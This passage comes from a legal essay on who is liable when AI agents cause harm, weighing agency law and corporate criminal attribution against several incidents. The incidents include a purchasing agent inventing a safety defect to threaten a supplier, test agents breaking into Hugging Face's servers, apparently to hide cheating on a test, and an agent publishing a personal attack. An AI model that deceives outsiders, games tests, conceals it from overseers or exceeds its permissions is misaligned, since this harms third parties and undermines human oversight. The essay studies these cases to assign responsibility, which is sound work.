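To classify a harmful step, a court would check the log for four things: whether a person set an overall goal, whether a chain of smaller goals connects it to the step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent crossed a high-risk line, such as affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation. The message about glass has a clear goal behind it and an obvious connection to the discount. The second agent also had permission to send email, and it asked nobody before threatening an outsider. Under Yao's scheme, a court would therefore treat the case as collaborative planning and look first to the vendor, which had built a negotiator that could make such threats without a check.

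Holding the vendor to that seems right, though letting the retailer off is harder to accept. Under Yao's reading, a user who only states a goal resembles someone who hires an independent contractor, and who generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. But the Restatement's test for an employee depends on the right to control the work, and Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* cites comments saying that a principal keeps this right even if it never uses it. If the retailer could have required a human to approve each message, it shouldn't be less responsible because it didn't. Otherwise the vaguest instruction would give the user the most protection. An independent contractor who speaks for a client can also make the client liable for a lie, because section 7.08 of the Restatement covers wrongs that a legal agent commits with apparent authority.

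Yao and DeMott also disagree about who is liable when an AI agent drifts from its goal. Yao thinks an agent that has replaced its goal is on a "computational frolic", which frees the user and leaves the developer strictly liable. DeMott thinks a program can't go on a frolic, so the user has no such excuse. Yao's approach better protects an individual whose assistant goes badly wrong, and it lets the victim claim against a party that can usually pay. But product liability mostly covers injuries and property damage, so it would do little for someone in the jam maker's position.

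The matplotlib case shows why Yao classifies the steps of an incident separately. It began as collaborative planning, when the operator set the agent to work on open-source code. It moved towards drift when the agent responded to a rejected contribution with a personal attack. Once the agent published the attack, the question was why nobody had to approve the post. In Yao's view, the operator's share of responsibility depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. Applying this scheme requires a reliable log, which the likely defendant often controls, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or suspiciously incomplete. Yao has not yet tested the proposal against court decisions.

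### What courts and tribunals have done

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, so it didn't need to find that the chatbot was a legal agent or had any intention. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a claim for financial loss caused by careless false information. According to Yao, the American version requires that the defendant supplied the information in the course of business for the guidance of someone else, who justifiably relied on it. An airline's advice to a passenger fits that description well, but a buyer's threat is hardly guidance, so the jam maker can't count on the same claim.

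In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff used agency law against the legal agent rather than the principal. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Title VII, the main US statute on job discrimination, counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Under Mobley's theory, the legal agent was Workday, not its software, because employers had handed part of their hiring to the company.

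In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let that theory go ahead. She read the complaint as describing software that took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than merely applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group more than others, whatever anyone intended. Agency law could therefore connect Workday to the employers' hiring without a finding that any person or program had a discriminatory purpose.

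The weak point is control, since employers can't see how the software ranks people. Chang answers that employers keep enough control because they can switch features off, override results, check the outputs or end the contract. Nearly every customer can end a contract, so if that were enough, most suppliers would be legal agents. The power to override individual rejections is more convincing because it is much closer to what a principal has over a human recruiter. Chang would also separate vendors whose software influences the decision from those that only store applications, which seems sensible.

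The case is still undecided. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join a nationwide group claim for age discrimination. Workday argued in January 2026 that the age-discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have accepted that argument, according to HR Dive, but the trial court rejected it, and in March Workday asked to appeal early. In June, the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made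 none of the decisions they challenge".

The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent concerned a hacking statute, but it fits DeMott's view that software is the instrument of the person who uses it.

### Whose business and whose purpose

Agency law can usually establish whose business an AI agent was doing from contracts, accounts and records of who started the agent, even when nobody understands why the agent did what it did. It is much worse at establishing whose purpose a harmful act served, yet the limit for frolics, the exception for disloyal legal agents and Yao's category of drift all depend on that purpose.

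| Case | Whose business the agent was doing | Whose purpose the harmful act served |
|---|---|---|
| Jam maker | The retailer's | The retailer's savings target, by means nobody there chose |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's | OpenAI's test, if the agents wanted solutions to copy; nobody's at OpenAI, if they were hiding their cheating |
| Philadelphia tip | Anthropic's | Unclear |
| Espionage campaign | The operators' | The operators' |
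| matplotlib post | The operator's | By the operator's account, not the operator's |

If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been OpenAI employees, OpenAI's own explanation of the break-in would make it more likely to be liable, because staff who steal answers to finish an assigned test are still trying to do their job. METR's explanation would make OpenAI less likely to be liable, because staff who attack an outsider to deceive their employer are closer to a "frolic", the legal term for leaving one's work to pursue one's own ends. It would be odd for Hugging Face's compensation to depend on which explanation is right, since the damage is the same either way.

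Courts have sometimes avoided this problem with human employees. Cheong and colleagues cite *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), in which a drunken sailor returning to his ship damaged the drydock that held it. He was not serving any purpose of the government's, but the Second Circuit held the government liable because it saw such behaviour as a characteristic risk of the activity. Cheong and colleagues argue that cases about drunkenness show how badly respondeat superior fits AI agents, which have no such failings. But the reasoning in *Bushey* may fit AI agents better than the Restatement's test does. A court could use test results and earlier incidents to decide whether false claims are a characteristic risk of negotiating software, without having to determine the agent's intent. In OpenAI's case, the more than 80 losses of control that California cites, or at least those that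 happened before July, would then matter more than the agents' motives.

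## Can a company's guilty mind be found in its people?

A civil court can make a company pay for harm that is a typical risk of its business without deciding what anyone there knew or intended. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, and a company has no mind apart from those of its people. US and English courts therefore attribute to the company what some of those people knew and wanted, but the two countries differ on whose minds count. American judges have also disagreed for decades about whether to add together what different employees knew and attribute the total to the company when no single employee knew enough to be guilty.

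### Any employee who acts for the company

In 1904, the New York Central railroad usually charged 23 cents per 100 pounds to carry sugar from New York to Detroit. Two of its managers privately agreed to charge 18 cents to one Detroit dealer, who could have shipped by boat instead. The railroad collected the full published rate and later refunded the difference, a crime under the federal Elkins Act. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the railroad $108,000.

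In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a criminal fine against a railroad for illegal rebates. The railroad had objected that the fine punished innocent shareholders, who couldn't have authorised a crime even if they had wanted to. Companies already paid damages for wrongs that employees committed at work, and the Court saw a criminal penalty as "only a step farther". Its reasons were largely practical, since laws that punished only individuals had failed to stop rebates, which benefited the railroads. The Elkins Act expressly required courts to treat an employee's act as the railroad's, but later courts have applied the same rule, respondeat superior, to federal crimes in general.

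*How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) sets out the current test. Prosecutors must prove that at least one employee, of any rank, met every element of the offence, including the state of mind. That employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. If a junior buyer had knowingly lied to the jam maker about glass to save the retailer money, and the lie amounted to a federal fraud, the retailer could be guilty of that fraud along with him.

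### The directing mind and the senior manager

English courts traditionally looked for a company's guilty mind only at the top of the company. In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket had advertised washing powder at a reduced price, run out of the reduced packs and put full-price ones on the shelf. The store manager had failed to check. The law allowed Tesco a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions. The House of Lords decided that the store manager was "another person" because he was not part of the company's directing mind. His failure was therefore not Tesco's, and the court overturned the company's conviction.

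Six weeks later, a member complained in Parliament that nobody had expected a large firm to "escape simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). The minister replied that he saw no need to act.

The Tesco offence didn't require a guilty mind, but courts used the same approach for offences that do. In a 2011 judgment, the Court of Appeal described the conventional position that a company is guilty only if its controlling officers, its "directing mind and will", committed the forbidden act with guilty intent. This favours large companies, whose controlling officers rarely commit forbidden acts themselves.

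*Meridian Global Funds v. Securities Commission* (1995) made the approach more flexible. Two of Meridian's investment managers had used funds under its management to buy a large stake in a New Zealand firm without telling the board. New Zealand law required investors to disclose such a stake as soon as they knew they held it. The Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, treated the chief investment officer's knowledge as the company's. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the purpose of each statute determines whose knowledge counts. If only the board's knowledge had counted, boards would have had an incentive to pay little attention to their investment managers.

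Parliament has since replaced much of this with a rule about senior managers. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company commits it too. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities are run, or in running them. The 2023 version of the rule covered only a list of economic crimes such as fraud and false accounting, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* repealed that version and, since June 29, 2026, has applied the rule to every offence in UK law.

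Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists computer misuse among the offences now covered. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) adds that a person's actual influence matters more than their job title, and that good compliance procedures are no defence. A company can be guilty even when it was the victim of its own manager's crime, whereas the American rule requires some intention to benefit the company.

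In the retailer case, the manager who typed the instruction would count if she ran purchasing for the whole chain, but probably not if she handled only jams and spreads.

### Adding up what employees know

Large companies divide their work, so the facts that make an act criminal may be spread among people who never share them. The best-known attempt to deal with this is the First Circuit's decision in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough handed one teller at the same branch several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received a single bundle of cash worth more than $10,000. Banks had to report any cash withdrawal above that amount, but this bank reported none of McDonough's until it received a subpoena.

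The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would make it a criminal for poor internal communication. The appeals court approved the instruction and called it necessary for an organisation that divides knowledge among its employees. It quoted an earlier case in which the judge had refused to let a trucking company plead innocence on the grounds that no single person had put the information together and "comprehended its full import".

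The offence required wilfulness as well as knowledge. The judge told the jury that it could find the bank had acted wilfully if a particular employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew that the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately didn't report one because McDonough was "a good customer".

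Nyquist and colleagues, of the law firm Covington & Burling, conclude from this that the conviction rested on Murphy's state of mind, so the court never needed to combine what different employees knew. On that reading, the case is less radical than its reputation. But the reading doesn't fit perfectly, because the jury acquitted Murphy of helping the bank to break the law, and the appeals court also relied on the staff's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. The indifference option doesn't depend on any one person's state of mind, so it belongs with theories that place fault in the organisation itself.

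Later courts have mostly refused to combine employees' intent as they combine employees' knowledge. A federal court in New York held in *First Equity v. Standard & Poor's* (1988) that a company may have the collective knowledge of its employees, but not a guilty state of mind that none of them had. In *LBS Bank* (1990), a Pennsylvania court accepted collective knowledge but said that specific intent can't be aggregated in the same way. Prosecutors who charged the utility Pacific Gas and Electric with wilfully breaking pipeline safety rules told the grand jury that it could consider the actions of all the employees together. The judge let the indictment stand in 2015, but told the trial jury the next year that the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had.

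The fullest criticism of combining employees' knowledge comes from the D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, in a civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC. The company advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material and certified that it had no conflicts of interest, while also working for firms with a stake in such recycling. The trial judge told the jury to combine the employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information". The appeals court threw out the fraud verdict because this instruction allowed the jury to find that SAIC lied knowingly even if no individual knew about both the contract and the conflict, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court considered this punishment for "negligence or mistake by another name".

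SAIC did not win outright. The court thought a jury could have found that particular employees knew enough. It also said a plaintiff may prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness by showing that a company's structure prevented it from learning the truth.

### What each rule finds at OpenAI

Before the July 7 restart, the warning signs were spread among three groups at OpenAI. One team had seen the message board in late May. The on-call staff had advised on June 27 that the test could continue. The leaders of the response, by OpenAI's account, didn't know about the board or why it mattered.

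On the published facts, nobody at OpenAI had the intent that the US hacking statute requires, and no doctrine of attribution can attribute to a company a state of mind that nobody had. The three doctrines differ more when applied to a hypothetical offence of recklessly releasing a dangerous agent. The table covers the elements of both offences.

| Element | Any employee (US) | Senior manager (UK) | Collective knowledge (US) |
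|---|---|---|---|
| Entering Hugging Face's servers | No employee did it | No manager did it | Adds up knowledge, not acts |
| Intending to enter them | Nobody did, on the published facts | Nobody did, on the published facts | Courts don't add up intent |
| Restarting the test | Yes, whoever approved it | Only if a senior manager approved it | Has to come from another rule |
| Knowing what agents had done in May and June | Yes, but in separate pieces | Only what senior managers knew | Yes, combined |
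| Consciously disregarding a risk to outsiders | Only if one employee saw the risk and went ahead | Only if a senior manager did | Doubtful |

Under the American rule, the on-call staff come closest to combining knowledge with a decision, since they found the message board and then advised against stopping. But they would have had to realise that the agents might attack an outsider. Their advice suggests they didn't think the danger was serious, which could be a bad mistake without being reckless. They also gave that advice ten days before the restart, which other people may have approved.

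On these facts, the English rule would probably exclude the observers and the on-call staff, who knew about the message board, and might include the leaders, who apparently didn't. The emails warning top executives about weak monitoring don't supply that knowledge. Section 250 also came into force two days after the on-call advice and eight days before the restart, so only the restart could fall under it. Even the restart may not be covered, because OpenAI presumably made that decision in the United States. If all the conduct took place outside the UK, the company is liable only if the offence would have covered the same conduct by the company itself.

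Collective knowledge is the most damaging approach for OpenAI. If its employees' knowledge is added together, OpenAI knew on July 7 that its agents had been getting online, that agents in this test had been writing to one another, and that something had just taken over the service they used. OpenAI couldn't deny this knowledge by saying that the significance was "not apparent" to its leaders, because the trucking case rejected almost the same argument.

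But recklessness requires a decision to run a known risk, and facts known separately by different people don't amount to such a decision. On the published account, the failure at OpenAI looks like the failed communication that worried the D.C. Circuit. OpenAI had also tightened access to the service before the restart and reported a flaw to the company that makes it. Those steps weren't enough, but they make it harder to argue that the people in charge ignored the danger they knew about.

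Some of the most relevant facts may not have been known to any employee. OpenAI's technical report describes two incidents in May in which agents doing other work used strangers' Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the later incident with the July break-in, and it doesn't say whether any employee noticed either incident at the time. If nobody did, the doctrine can't count the incidents, because it adds up what employees know, not what a company's logs contain.

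### When no employee did the work

The Supreme Court justified the American rule in 1909 on the ground that a company "can only act through its agents and officers". At the time, everything a company did was done by some person, and a prosecutor could ask what that person had been thinking. No employee wrote the message to the jam maker, so a prosecutor can't look for intent in the person who wrote it. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) applies this point to Hugging Face, arguing that both the American and the English rule require a human being with a guilty mind, and that an AI is neither an employee nor a senior manager.

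Collective knowledge has the same weakness. The inspectors' knowledge that the jars were clean counts as the retailer's, but no employee knew about the accusation. A court that combined what all the employees knew still could not find that the company knew it had lied.

Replacing junior employees with AI agents weakens the American rule more than the English one. If a retailer replaces a junior buyer with an AI agent, an American prosecutor can no longer attribute the buyer's state of mind to the company, while an English prosecutor loses very little because the buyer's state of mind never counted as the company's. The broader a country's rule, the more a company can escape it by automating junior jobs, even if nobody plans it.

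Current policy makes a prosecution even less likely. According to Nyquist and colleagues, senior US Justice Department officials said in December 2025 that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal penalty against a company only when they could also charge an individual. Prosecutors may find no individual to charge when the harm passed through an AI agent. One of the officials, Matthew Galeotti, specifically opposed holding companies liable for knowledge scattered around the organisation. He allowed for exceptions, and a later administration could change the policy.

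The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would repair the rule by treating an AI system as an employee when a company controls it and benefits from what it does. Slabe calls this elegant but objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on how good its safeguards were. Courts would also have to infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful behaviour, which can be hard to prove. Umenweke's *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026) similarly proposes attributing an AI system's actions to the company that makes the system part of its decision-making.

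The repair might also fail in the Hugging Face example. The American rule would still require the agents to have acted at least partly for OpenAI's benefit, and a court might find that they hadn't, based on METR's account of their motives.

### "Somebody chose to deploy it"

A prosecutor can instead examine the mind of the employee who bought the purchasing agent, connected it to the retailer's email and gave it a task. This is enough if the employee intended the crime. If the manager had told the agent to invent a safety problem, the American rule would apply as easily as if she had dictated the letter to a secretary.

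But the person who deployed the agent was usually thinking about something other than the harm, as the manager was thinking about costs. If an offence requires a knowing lie, a deliberate decision to buy software isn't enough. Deploying the agent was a human act, but a prosecutor still has to prove the state of mind that the offence requires about the harm.

In a large company, a harmful action may also result from several people's choices rather than one. At OpenAI, some people trained the research model to persist, some switched off the usual safeguards, some approved the restart and some launched the agents. Each choice was deliberate, and each may look defensible given what that person knew. Treating them as one reckless decision by OpenAI would mean combining different people's states of mind, which the courts after *Bank of New England* have refused to do.

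The reply becomes stronger the longer an agent runs, because leaving it on after a warning is a new choice, made with more knowledge than the choice to switch it on. The English rule may be useful here because letting agents handle all of a company's purchasing or billing is the kind of decision senior managers make. A store manager in 1971 could fail to check a shelf without involving Tesco's directing mind. A director who puts an AI agent in charge of every shelf, learns that it misstates prices and leaves it running is a much better candidate for the company's guilty mind, if knowledge or recklessness is enough for the offence.

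That gives the director a reason not to learn about the prices. In American civil law, the statute behind the SAIC case partly addresses this problem by treating deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent bill the government and ensures that no employee ever looks at the codes it enters. Nobody there knows that the bills are false, and combining the employees' knowledge won't change that. But under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the government could use this arrangement as evidence that the hospital was reckless or deliberately ignorant.

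## Can a company's guilty mind be found in its systems or its failure to prevent harm?

A hospital that decides nobody will read the bills its AI agent writes has made a choice about how it operates, even if no employee ever learns that a bill is false. Some lawyers would judge the hospital by that choice rather than look for a guilty employee. They disagree about what should count against it: its culture, its systems, the conduct of its AI agents or the precautions it didn't take.

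### A culture that tolerates the offence

Under section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code, enacted in 1995, a company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove authorisation or permission by showing that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. This culture includes the policies, rules and practices of the part of the company where the offence took place.

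Suppose the retailer pays its purchasing staff bonuses based only on savings, and they forward the agent's invented quotes to one another as jokes. A prosecutor could argue that the department tolerated lying to suppliers, although nobody there knew about the glass. The act is harder to prove, because section 12.2 of the Code counts an act as the company's only if an employee, agent or officer committed it, and no such person wrote to the jam maker. The retailer could therefore have a guilty mind without having committed the act in law.

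At OpenAI, two employees warned that monitoring was thin, and executives replied that the tests had to move quickly. The exchange is evidence of a hurried culture, which is not the same as a culture that tolerates breaking into other companies. The evidence fits better with a failure to maintain a culture of compliance.

*Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality* (Bant and Faugno, 2024) reports that no court had yet decided a case on the culture provisions. One prosecution reached trial, but the judge dismissed it before the jury could consider it, partly because the offence required dishonesty, which section 12.3 doesn't mention. Fraud usually requires dishonesty too, so a prosecutor in the jam maker's case could meet the same obstacle. The Australian Law Reform Commission has recommended repealing the part about failing to maintain a culture, because it makes prosecutors prove beyond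 reasonable doubt that something did not exist. Judges do consider a company's culture when they set civil penalties.

### What a company's systems reveal

Elise Bant's own theory, Systems Intentionality, is more precise. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) argues that a company reveals its state of mind through the systems of conduct it adopts and runs. She compares the company to a cook with a recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook means to bake a cake, whether a helper or a food processor beats the eggs, and even if the helper hopes the cake will fail. A cook who talks about cake but makes pancakes every time and never changes the recipe means to make pancakes.

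For a company, the reasoning goes like this:

- A system exists to coordinate conduct, so the company intends that conduct.
- The company knows the features that the system needs in order to work.
- Whether it also intends a particular result is a separate question, which a court answers from the system's features, including the steps the company left out.
- If the company says that the result was a mistake, it has to prove it. This gets harder each time the result recurs and the company changes nothing.

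The theory counts an employee's knowledge only as far as it bears on that person's role in a system, so it differs from adding up what employees know. Bant and Faugno take an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales. One employee knows that a debtor will default, another knows that the firm can't survive without the money, and the chair, who knows neither fact, announces that the firm is sound. If the two employees have no connected roles, the firm doesn't know that the announcement is false. But if the firm runs a system that keeps bad news from the board, it has made the announcement recklessly. At OpenAI, the on-call staff in June and the leaders of the response in July seem to have belonged to one system for handling incidents, so the staff's knowledge of the message board would probably count. The team that saw a message board in May might have had no role in that system.

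Two judges of Australia's highest court adopted similar reasoning in August 2024. *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (Bant, 2024) describes the case, which concerned Captain Cook College. The college earned government fees for every student still enrolled on a set date, and each student took on a debt of 120% of the course fee. While the college checked that students understood the debt and could do the course, about half of students withdrew before that date. It then dropped the checks, and its income from the scheme rose from A$326,125 in August 2015 to about A$18.9 million that December. Many students owed money for courses they would never start. The college said that it hadn't intended its recruiters to mislead anyone.

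In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia unanimously found that the college had acted unconscionably, which consumer law forbids. In separate judgments, Justices Gordon and Edelman each used the college's system to find that it had done so knowingly and intentionally. Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems".

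How far this reasoning extends is still uncertain. Bant considers it arguable that two more of the seven judges endorsed Gordon's analysis. In a message to fellow lawyers, *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability* (Bant, 2024), she adds that the analysis could also apply in criminal law. However, the case was civil, and she is judging the reception of her own theory. Edelman also referred to systems built with the authority of the people who control the company, and Bant worries that this would lead courts to look again for a responsible human. The college was an easy case in that respect, because people there knew what the checks were for and removed them. The regulator also pursued one executive personally.

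### From recipes to AI agents

Bant explicitly includes automated tools in the theory and treats their default settings as evidence of what the company intended. A system that deducts fees until somebody intervenes reflects a different intention from one that deducts nothing without clear authority. Bant's *Rethinking Public Responsibility* applies the theory to Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government introduced in 2016 to recover supposed welfare debts. The government first said the scheme protected the welfare system, then spoke of "administrative error" as complaints grew. Bant finds that the organisation had a culpable state of mind, which goes well beyond the mistakes its ministers and officials admitted.

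An AI agent chooses its own means, unlike Robodebt, which applied a formula that people had chosen. Bant writes that "code has no autonomy in decision-making", which is fair for a formula but doubtful for the agent that wrote to the jam maker. The retailer's "recipe" contained a target, a deadline and an instruction to negotiate firmly, but it didn't tell the agent to make up a claim about glass.

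The most serious objection to the theory that a company's guilty mind can be found in its systems is that a carefully designed system can still do things its designers never wanted. How often this happens matters a great deal. Suppose a vendor's tests show that its agent makes up a safety finding in one message out of 200, and the agent sends 50,000 messages a year. The vendor knows to expect about 250 false findings, even though it can't predict which suppliers will receive them. It would be hard to call any one of them an accident. If the vendor had found none in extensive testing and one appeared in a million live messages, a mistake would be much easier to prove. Even in the first case, the vendor has knowledge rather than purpose, unless the false findings help sell the product.

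For the Hugging Face break-in, the answer depends on how broadly a court describes the system. On a narrow description, the system was a test in which agents were supposed to use only the listed flaws, so the break-in departed from it and looks like a mistake. A broader description would include that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of persistent agents with some safeguards off, and did so again after agents had misused an internal service, which makes the break-in less surprising. Bant would have the court choose the level of generality that suits the legal issue, but in this case that choice nearly decides the outcome. Even the broad description suggests recklessness more than a wish to enter Hugging Face.

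### Counting the AI's conduct as the company's

*Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) proposes counting an AI system's conduct as a company's when the company has substantial control over the system and benefits substantially from it. Signs of control include the power to design, monitor, modify, override or shut down the algorithm.

Uber had all of these powers over the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, so on this account Uber killed her. Wanda Holbrook's case is less clear. An industrial robot killed her in 2015 at the car-parts plant where she worked. Her employer benefited from the robot but apparently hadn't designed it, and may not have been able to modify or stop it. If another company had those powers, it might be the right defendant.

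Both the retailer and the vendor could meet this test. The retailer gets the discount and can switch the agent off, while the vendor designed the agent, can modify it and earns fees from it. Diamantis concedes that sorting out several companies' shares of control and benefit will be expensive and hard to predict. He still prefers a flexible standard, because companies would find ways around a fixed list of powers or a dollar threshold.

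OpenAI designed and monitored the agents that attacked Hugging Face, could stop them, and benefited from testing them. The test is whether the company benefits from the algorithm in general, so it wouldn't matter much that the agents attacked to hide their cheating. But *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) would make the company liable just as if the algorithm were a human employee, so the agents' motive could matter.

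An act alone rarely makes a company guilty, so Diamantis (2019) also proposes a way to find fault, which he calls parity. A company that uses algorithms in employees' roles should be treated as having the same mental states as a company whose employees behave in the same pattern. If thirty buyers at a rival chain had told thirty suppliers about glass that didn't exist, and the rival had kept the savings, most people would conclude that the rival was lying on purpose. They should conclude the same about the retailer if its agent sent those thirty messages. Parity is harder to apply if the agent sent only one message to one jam maker, because that isn't much of a pattern.

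If 700 employees of a company spent days breaking into another company, a court would probably infer that their employer wanted them to. Under parity, a court would draw the same inference about OpenAI and its agents, even though, on the published facts, OpenAI did not want the break-in. A fair court would also have to count OpenAI's attempts to contain the agents as part of the pattern of conduct, which would make the inference much weaker.

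Knowledge raises a similar difficulty. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis takes the philosophical idea that a person's mind can include aids such as a calculator or a Rolodex, and extends a company's mind to the algorithms it thinks with. The clean inspection record in the second agent's files could then count as something the retailer knew. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) tries to turn this kind of corporate knowledge into measures that a court could check. This approach risks treating a company as knowing everything in its logs. A company that keeps millions of pages of transcripts doesn't know everything in them, just as a person doesn't know everything in an encyclopedia they own, at least until something brings the relevant page to their attention.

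### The offence of failing to prevent

British law has a simpler rule for some crimes. Since September 1, 2025, section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has made it an offence for a large organisation to fail to prevent fraud, according to Financier Worldwide's *Enhancing corporate transparency and combatting economic crime in the UK* (2025). Prosecutors must prove that a person associated with the organisation committed a fraud intending to benefit the organisation, but they need not prove that its directors knew. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

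A company can commit the section 199 offence without having a guilty mind, but only if the person who committed the fraud had one. The retailer therefore commits no offence under that section unless somebody, such as a manager who hoped for the lie, committed the fraud.

Slabe also proposes an offence that would not require a guilty person. A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by law, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Using a system internally would count as deploying it. The system's knowledge and intentions would be irrelevant. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to stop the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

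This fits the Hugging Face case closely. OpenAI developed the models and used them internally, so the main dispute over the prosecution's case would be whether the damage was large enough. If it was, OpenAI would have to defend its precautions in public, including the June 27 advice and the July 7 restart. Slabe points out that Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI instead of suing. That made commercial sense for a smaller company, but it shows why he doesn't want to rely on victims to bring such evidence to court.

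The offence fits the retailer case poorly. The retailer deployed the agent but didn't develop it. The vendor built the agent on a model that the laboratory had trained, so each could argue that the other was the developer. The jam maker's loss might also fall below the threshold.

### Slabe against Diamantis

One of Slabe's three reasons for preferring a new offence to Diamantis's repair of the existing rules is that the repair ignores a company's safeguards. Diamantis's best reply is that his test of control and benefit covers only the act. He would leave fault to a separate theory, such as Pamela Bucy's, which looks for a corporate ethos that encouraged the crime, or William Laufer's, which compares the company with an average one of similar size and structure. Good safeguards could count in the company's favour under either theory. The reply is weaker for his 2022 proposal, because American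 companies can be guilty of an employee's crime despite a good compliance programme.

Slabe also doubts that prosecutors could easily prove a pattern of harm, since this could take an investigation as complex and costly as METR's. Diamantis admits that his approach is expensive, but he weighs the expense against the harm of leaving victims with no remedy. AI agents leave fuller records than employees do, but the defendant usually holds them. Slabe's offence has the advantage here, because a company that needs to prove its precautions has a reason to produce its records.

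The last objection is that prosecutors would still have to fit an AI's conduct into the elements of an existing crime, instead of just proving harm and a link to the company's system. Diamantis sees using existing crimes as a strength because they cover every recognised kind of corporate harm, and because judges, who created much of the law of corporate liability, could extend it without waiting for a legislature. A conviction for fraud would also describe what happened to the jam maker better than a conviction for failing to prevent harm.

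Slabe's offence probably works better for a single large accident at a laboratory, and Diamantis's approach for a business whose agents tell many small lies.

### Officers who didn't know

Slabe cites two Supreme Court cases about company officers to show that his idea isn't foreign to American law. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a drug company had shipped adulterated and mislabelled drugs. The jury convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich, but couldn't agree on a verdict against the company. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors found signs of rodents in a supermarket chain's Baltimore warehouse and wrote to the chain's president, John Park. They found more when they returned. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250.

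The Supreme Court upheld both convictions. Prosecutors had to show that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and the power to prevent or correct the violation, but not that he had taken part in it or known about it. An officer who was powerless to prevent or correct the violation is not guilty. If Congress applied the same rule to AI testing, an executive with authority over OpenAI's tests couldn't defend themselves by saying that nobody had mentioned the message board.

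These cases support Slabe only in part. They concern food and drugs, where Congress wanted people in charge to take special care, and the penalties were small. *Park* also didn't reverse the burden of proof. An officer who claims to have been powerless must produce some evidence, but the government must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to act. Slabe's other American precedent is the crime behind TD Bank's 2024 guilty plea, failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. That crime requires wilfulness, which the offence he proposes would not.

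### Who has to prove what

The table treats each rule as if it applied where the events took place.

| Approach | The accuser proves | The company proves | Retailer case | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate culture | A culture that led to the offence, and an act by an employee, agent or officer | Nothing | Probably fails, because software wrote the message | Probably fails for the same reason |
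| Bant | A system that the company adopted, and the state of mind its features reveal | Any mistake it claims | Weak for one message, strong for many | Depends on how broadly the court describes the system |
| Diamantis | Control, benefit, and fault, for example from a pattern of conduct | Nothing | The act counts; one message hardly shows fault | The act counts; fault is disputed |
| Section 199 | A fraud by an associated person who meant to benefit the company | Reasonable procedures | Fails unless a person committed the fraud | Fails: no person committed a fraud |
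| Slabe | Harm above the threshold, from a system the company developed and deployed | Reasonable precautions | Doesn't cover the retailer; may cover the vendor | Covers OpenAI if the harm was large enough |

### Bad luck and paper compliance

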